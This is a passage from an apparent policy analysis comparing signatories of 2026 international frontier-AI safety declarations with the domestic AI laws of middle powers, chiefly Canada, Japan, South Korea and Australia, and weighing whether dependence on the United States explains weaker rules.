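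Participation in that treaty is also uneven. Schwab and colleagues point out that eleven countries outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, five of them Latin American. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. The September call is geographically broader, with signatories from Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan.

### Who signed

At its launch, the September call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed instead of their heads of government.

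The table uses the launch-day list for September and the Dutch government's list of 10 November for Paris.

| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, European Commission, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
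| Paris declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies, Paris declaration only | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

France may belong in the top row. It was missing on launch day but reportedly appeared on a list dated 24 September. If so, its absence lasted only three days and is poor evidence that Macron disagreed with the call.

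Only eight of the EU's 27 members were on the September launch list. Some reports counted the EU itself as a signatory because von der Leyen signed, but her signature cannot commit the other 19 governments.

The Paris list is somewhat uncertain because the Canadian and Dutch governments published different versions. Canada's first version had six countries, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. According to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), it also included the Japanese company Sakana AI and four non-profit groups, among them LawZero and SaferAI. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, added the three countries but left out Sakana AI and the non-profit groups.

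The nine countries on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, including France as host. All nine may have signed, some too late for the Canadian list, or a Dutch official may have confused participants with signatories. The Dutch page states plainly that the nine signed, so Britain and Japan probably did, but a statement from either government confirming its signature would be stronger evidence.

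### Stated reasons and likely ones

Støre gave his reason a few days before the launch. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with the arms industry, where the government would have stepped in if three company heads had said they were losing control of their products. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that he wanted his country to benefit from AI but thought safeguards would require international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

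Neither leader mentioned dependence on American models. It may still have influenced them, since a small country that cannot regulate a developer effectively has more to gain from an international agreement. Under the September call, every region would also have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That may have attracted Kenya and South Africa, though this is an inference from the text, and their leaders did not give it as a reason.

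Germany and the Commission may be missing from the Paris list because neither was among the participants named by the French presidency. There is no public evidence that either objected to the text. They may not have been invited, or may have declined for reasons that had little to do with AI.

In a newspaper interview published on the day of the Paris meeting, Macron said he would pursue European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He described the effort as the beginning of frontier AI regulation. Much of the interview concerned children, and he argued for checking models before children could use them. The voluntary declaration could therefore be a step towards law, although Macron had called the AI Act a bad idea in 2023.

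The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. His presence makes it less likely that the Trump administration saw the meeting itself as hostile, but does not show how it would react to a binding version of the same commitments.

Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more technical exchanges on evaluating risks but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. That position would let Japan support common tests without copying the AI Act. Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

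### Agreements between two countries

Middle powers have also been making smaller agreements, and Canada has been particularly active. In June 2026, just after announcing an agreement with Macron on protecting shared classified information, Carney said that his idea of middle powers uniting against "hegemons" was gaining support (Gowling, 2026, *Carney says his middle-powers doctrine is 'gaining real traction'*).

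That agreement could matter for frontier AI. The Paris signatories promised to publish only non-sensitive findings, but the most important findings may be too dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model helps with a cyber attack. Governments need a secure way to exchange those findings.

Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI in February and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance", according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Canada and Australia also agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on evaluation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the agreement builds on joint work on AI-generated content. These arrangements may help governments learn about models, but they do not require developers to provide those models.

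### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues makes it possible to compare international promises with domestic rules. It covers the laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and examines them provision by provision instead of giving each country one overall score.

The researchers looked for four things: duties to assess systemic risk, ways to evaluate and verify models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. If a jurisdiction had no provision in an area, they recorded the confirmed absence, to distinguish a missing law from one that nobody had searched for. Local specialists helped check the findings, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

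| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---:|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with something in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding texts that do not define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Jurisdictions with a binding evaluation duty on model developers | Only the EU |

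A single sentence in a strategy is enough to count a jurisdiction among the 16 active ones, so that total may overstate how much they have done. The five with more than one provision in every area have a better claim to full coverage, though even they may leave some of it to guidance.

Prohibitions also tend to take effect too late to control a frontier model. They were nearly four times as likely to address how people use an AI system as what it can do. The researchers argue that enforcing a prohibition on use has to wait until harm occurs.

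The 22% figure counts provisions, not their effects. Suppose Country A has only two provisions, both binding duties for developers, and Country B has the same two duties plus 18 recommendations. Binding law would account for 100% of provisions in Country A and 10% in Country B, although developers would face identical obligations. A low percentage can therefore mean either little binding law or a lot of guidance. The absence of a binding evaluation duty outside the EU is more useful for judging how demanding the rules are.

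The study is a working paper, and its researchers are still inviting comments and revising the data. Anyone can download their lists of laws, institutions and definitions, but outside researchers must request the records for individual provisions before they can check every coding decision behind the 22%. The study covers only risk controls, so it leaves out programmes for computing power, skills and local-language AI, which many governments consider more urgent.

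The study excludes any jurisdiction that hosts a frontier developer, which removes the United States and China. This makes sense for a study of middle powers but leaves no comparison group. If most of the 20 jurisdictions have weak duties, the reason could be that they depend on foreign developers, or that most governments have weak duties.

Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps among middle powers that earlier research, which they cite, had found in California's SB 53. The law had no way to add up related incidents that were individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The overlap suggests that foreign dependence is not the only cause of these gaps. California is only one case, but it has more direct power over leading developers than any of the 20 middle powers in the study.

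### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia

All four of these countries are close American partners, but their laws and main domestic pressures differ.

| Country | Law on frontier developers | Main domestic force | Main tie to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No binding AI-specific duties | Building up Cohere and Canadian AI | Trade |
| Japan | A 2025 law without penalties | Raising low use of AI | Defence, trade |
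| South Korea | Binding risk-management duties, with small fines | Promoting national developers while reassuring the public | Defence, trade |
| Australia | No binding AI-specific duties | Productivity and investment | Defence |

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, the AI minister under Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, later said that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

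The bill died two weeks before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot easily explain its end. That pressure may help explain why Carney did not revive the bill, because his government was trying to protect trade with the United States. But his government was also putting public money into Cohere, and a government can soften its rules to help a domestic company without any foreign threat. Some prominent Canadian researchers favoured regulation, and BetaKit notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been calling for the kinds of measures in the Paris declaration.

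Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act requires companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but it has no fines. The government's main worry was that Japan was falling behind. In an official survey for the 2024 fiscal year, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with about 69% in the United States. Ministers therefore had a domestic reason to avoid discouraging companies, regardless of the US government's view of the law.

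South Korea went further in December 2024, when its National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act requires developers of systems above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations (ten times the EU AI Act's) to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to prepare for safety incidents. Large foreign companies also need a representative in South Korea.

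These duties do not include testing by an outside evaluator, which may be why Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty outside the EU. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum of at least €15 million for developers of general-purpose models.

South Korea's high threshold also suits its industrial policy. The government is paying for national AI models, but few if any Korean developers have trained one with enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the strictest duties would fall mainly on American companies. This weakens the case against Moravcsik's emphasis on producers, since a government that favours local companies has little reason to oppose duties that fall mainly on their foreign competitors.

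Those duties could still cause trouble with Washington. In a trade agreement of November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The AI Basic Act applies the same threshold to all developers, but a US official could object that only American developers reach it.

Australia moved in the opposite direction from South Korea. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models, including testing and human oversight. Its Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, then recommended pausing the proposal until officials had identified gaps in existing laws. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan without the mandatory guardrails and promised an AI safety institute instead.

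The reversal came in Trump's first year back in office, so fear of American retaliation may have contributed. But in the same month Australia began enforcing its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which affected several large American companies. The government was evidently willing to annoy those companies when it had strong support at home. The guardrails received less public attention, and their opponents had a more organised economic case.

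Trade treaties also constrain some middle powers. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico prevents the three governments from demanding access to a program's source code as a condition of sale. Japan has a similar agreement with the United States. The older American trade agreements with South Korea and Australia do not have this clause.

The treaties' source code clause would not prevent most tests of an AI model, because an evaluator can question the model without seeing any source code. The treaties also allow access to source code for specific investigations. Routine inspections of training software would be harder to require, and it is unclear whether a model's parameters count as source code. A testing law therefore needs careful design, but the clause does not justify going without one.

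### Does greater dependence go with weaker duties?

The answer depends partly on which kind of dependence one measures. Exports and American troops are two rough indicators.

| Country | Approximate share of goods exports going to the United States, 2024 | Approximate number of American troops | Binding duties for frontier developers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Canada | 75% | Few | None |
| Japan | 20% | 55,000 | None with penalties |
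| South Korea | 19% | 28,500 | Yes, but with small fines |
| Australia | 5% | Up to 2,500 marines on rotation | None |

Dependence on trade with the United States does not by itself explain which middle powers have frontier AI laws. Canada sells most of its exports there and Australia sells very little, but neither has such a law. Japan and South Korea have similar trade and defence ties but chose different rules. South Korea ranks in the middle on both kinds of ties, so neither explains why it has the strictest duties.

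Neither indicator measures how much a country depends on access to foreign technology. South Korea has several domestic models that could replace some American ones, so it may have less to fear from a cut-off than its military ties suggest. A country could also be strong in one part of the supply chain, such as memory chips, and exposed in another, such as cloud services.

The policies are just as hard to rank. South Korea has a binding law, but a fine of $20,000 will not worry a large developer. Japan has no fines, but a company that wants government contracts or good relations with officials may follow its guidance anyway. South Korea would be clearly ahead in a ranking based on the wording of the laws, but all four countries might be close together in one based on the consequences of ignoring them.

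Four cases would be too few to test the theory even with perfect measurements. If dependence had no effect and exactly one of the four countries adopted a strict law by chance, that country would still be the least dependent one a quarter of the time. If a researcher tried three unrelated measures of dependence, the chance that at least one would appear to support the theory would be 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%.

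Another problem with comparing the four decisions in 2026 is that it mixes choices made under different American governments. Three of the four have important origins before Trump's second term: South Korea passed its law in December 2024, Canada's bill died the next month, and Japan was already planning light rules. Only Australia clearly changed course after that term began.

Among these four countries, signing joint statements is a poor guide to domestic law. South Korea has the most demanding law but appears on neither list of signatories. Canada appears on both but has no comparable law. Australia signed the September call nine months after dropping its mandatory guardrails. Japan, which probably signed in Paris, has a law without penalties.

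Even the full sample of 20 jurisdictions would not solve the problem, because only the EU has a binding evaluation duty for model developers. Any feature that sets the EU apart could explain that duty, such as its large market, its powerful central regulator or its long history of product-safety law. A better test would follow each country over several years and compare its rules just before and after a specific American threat.
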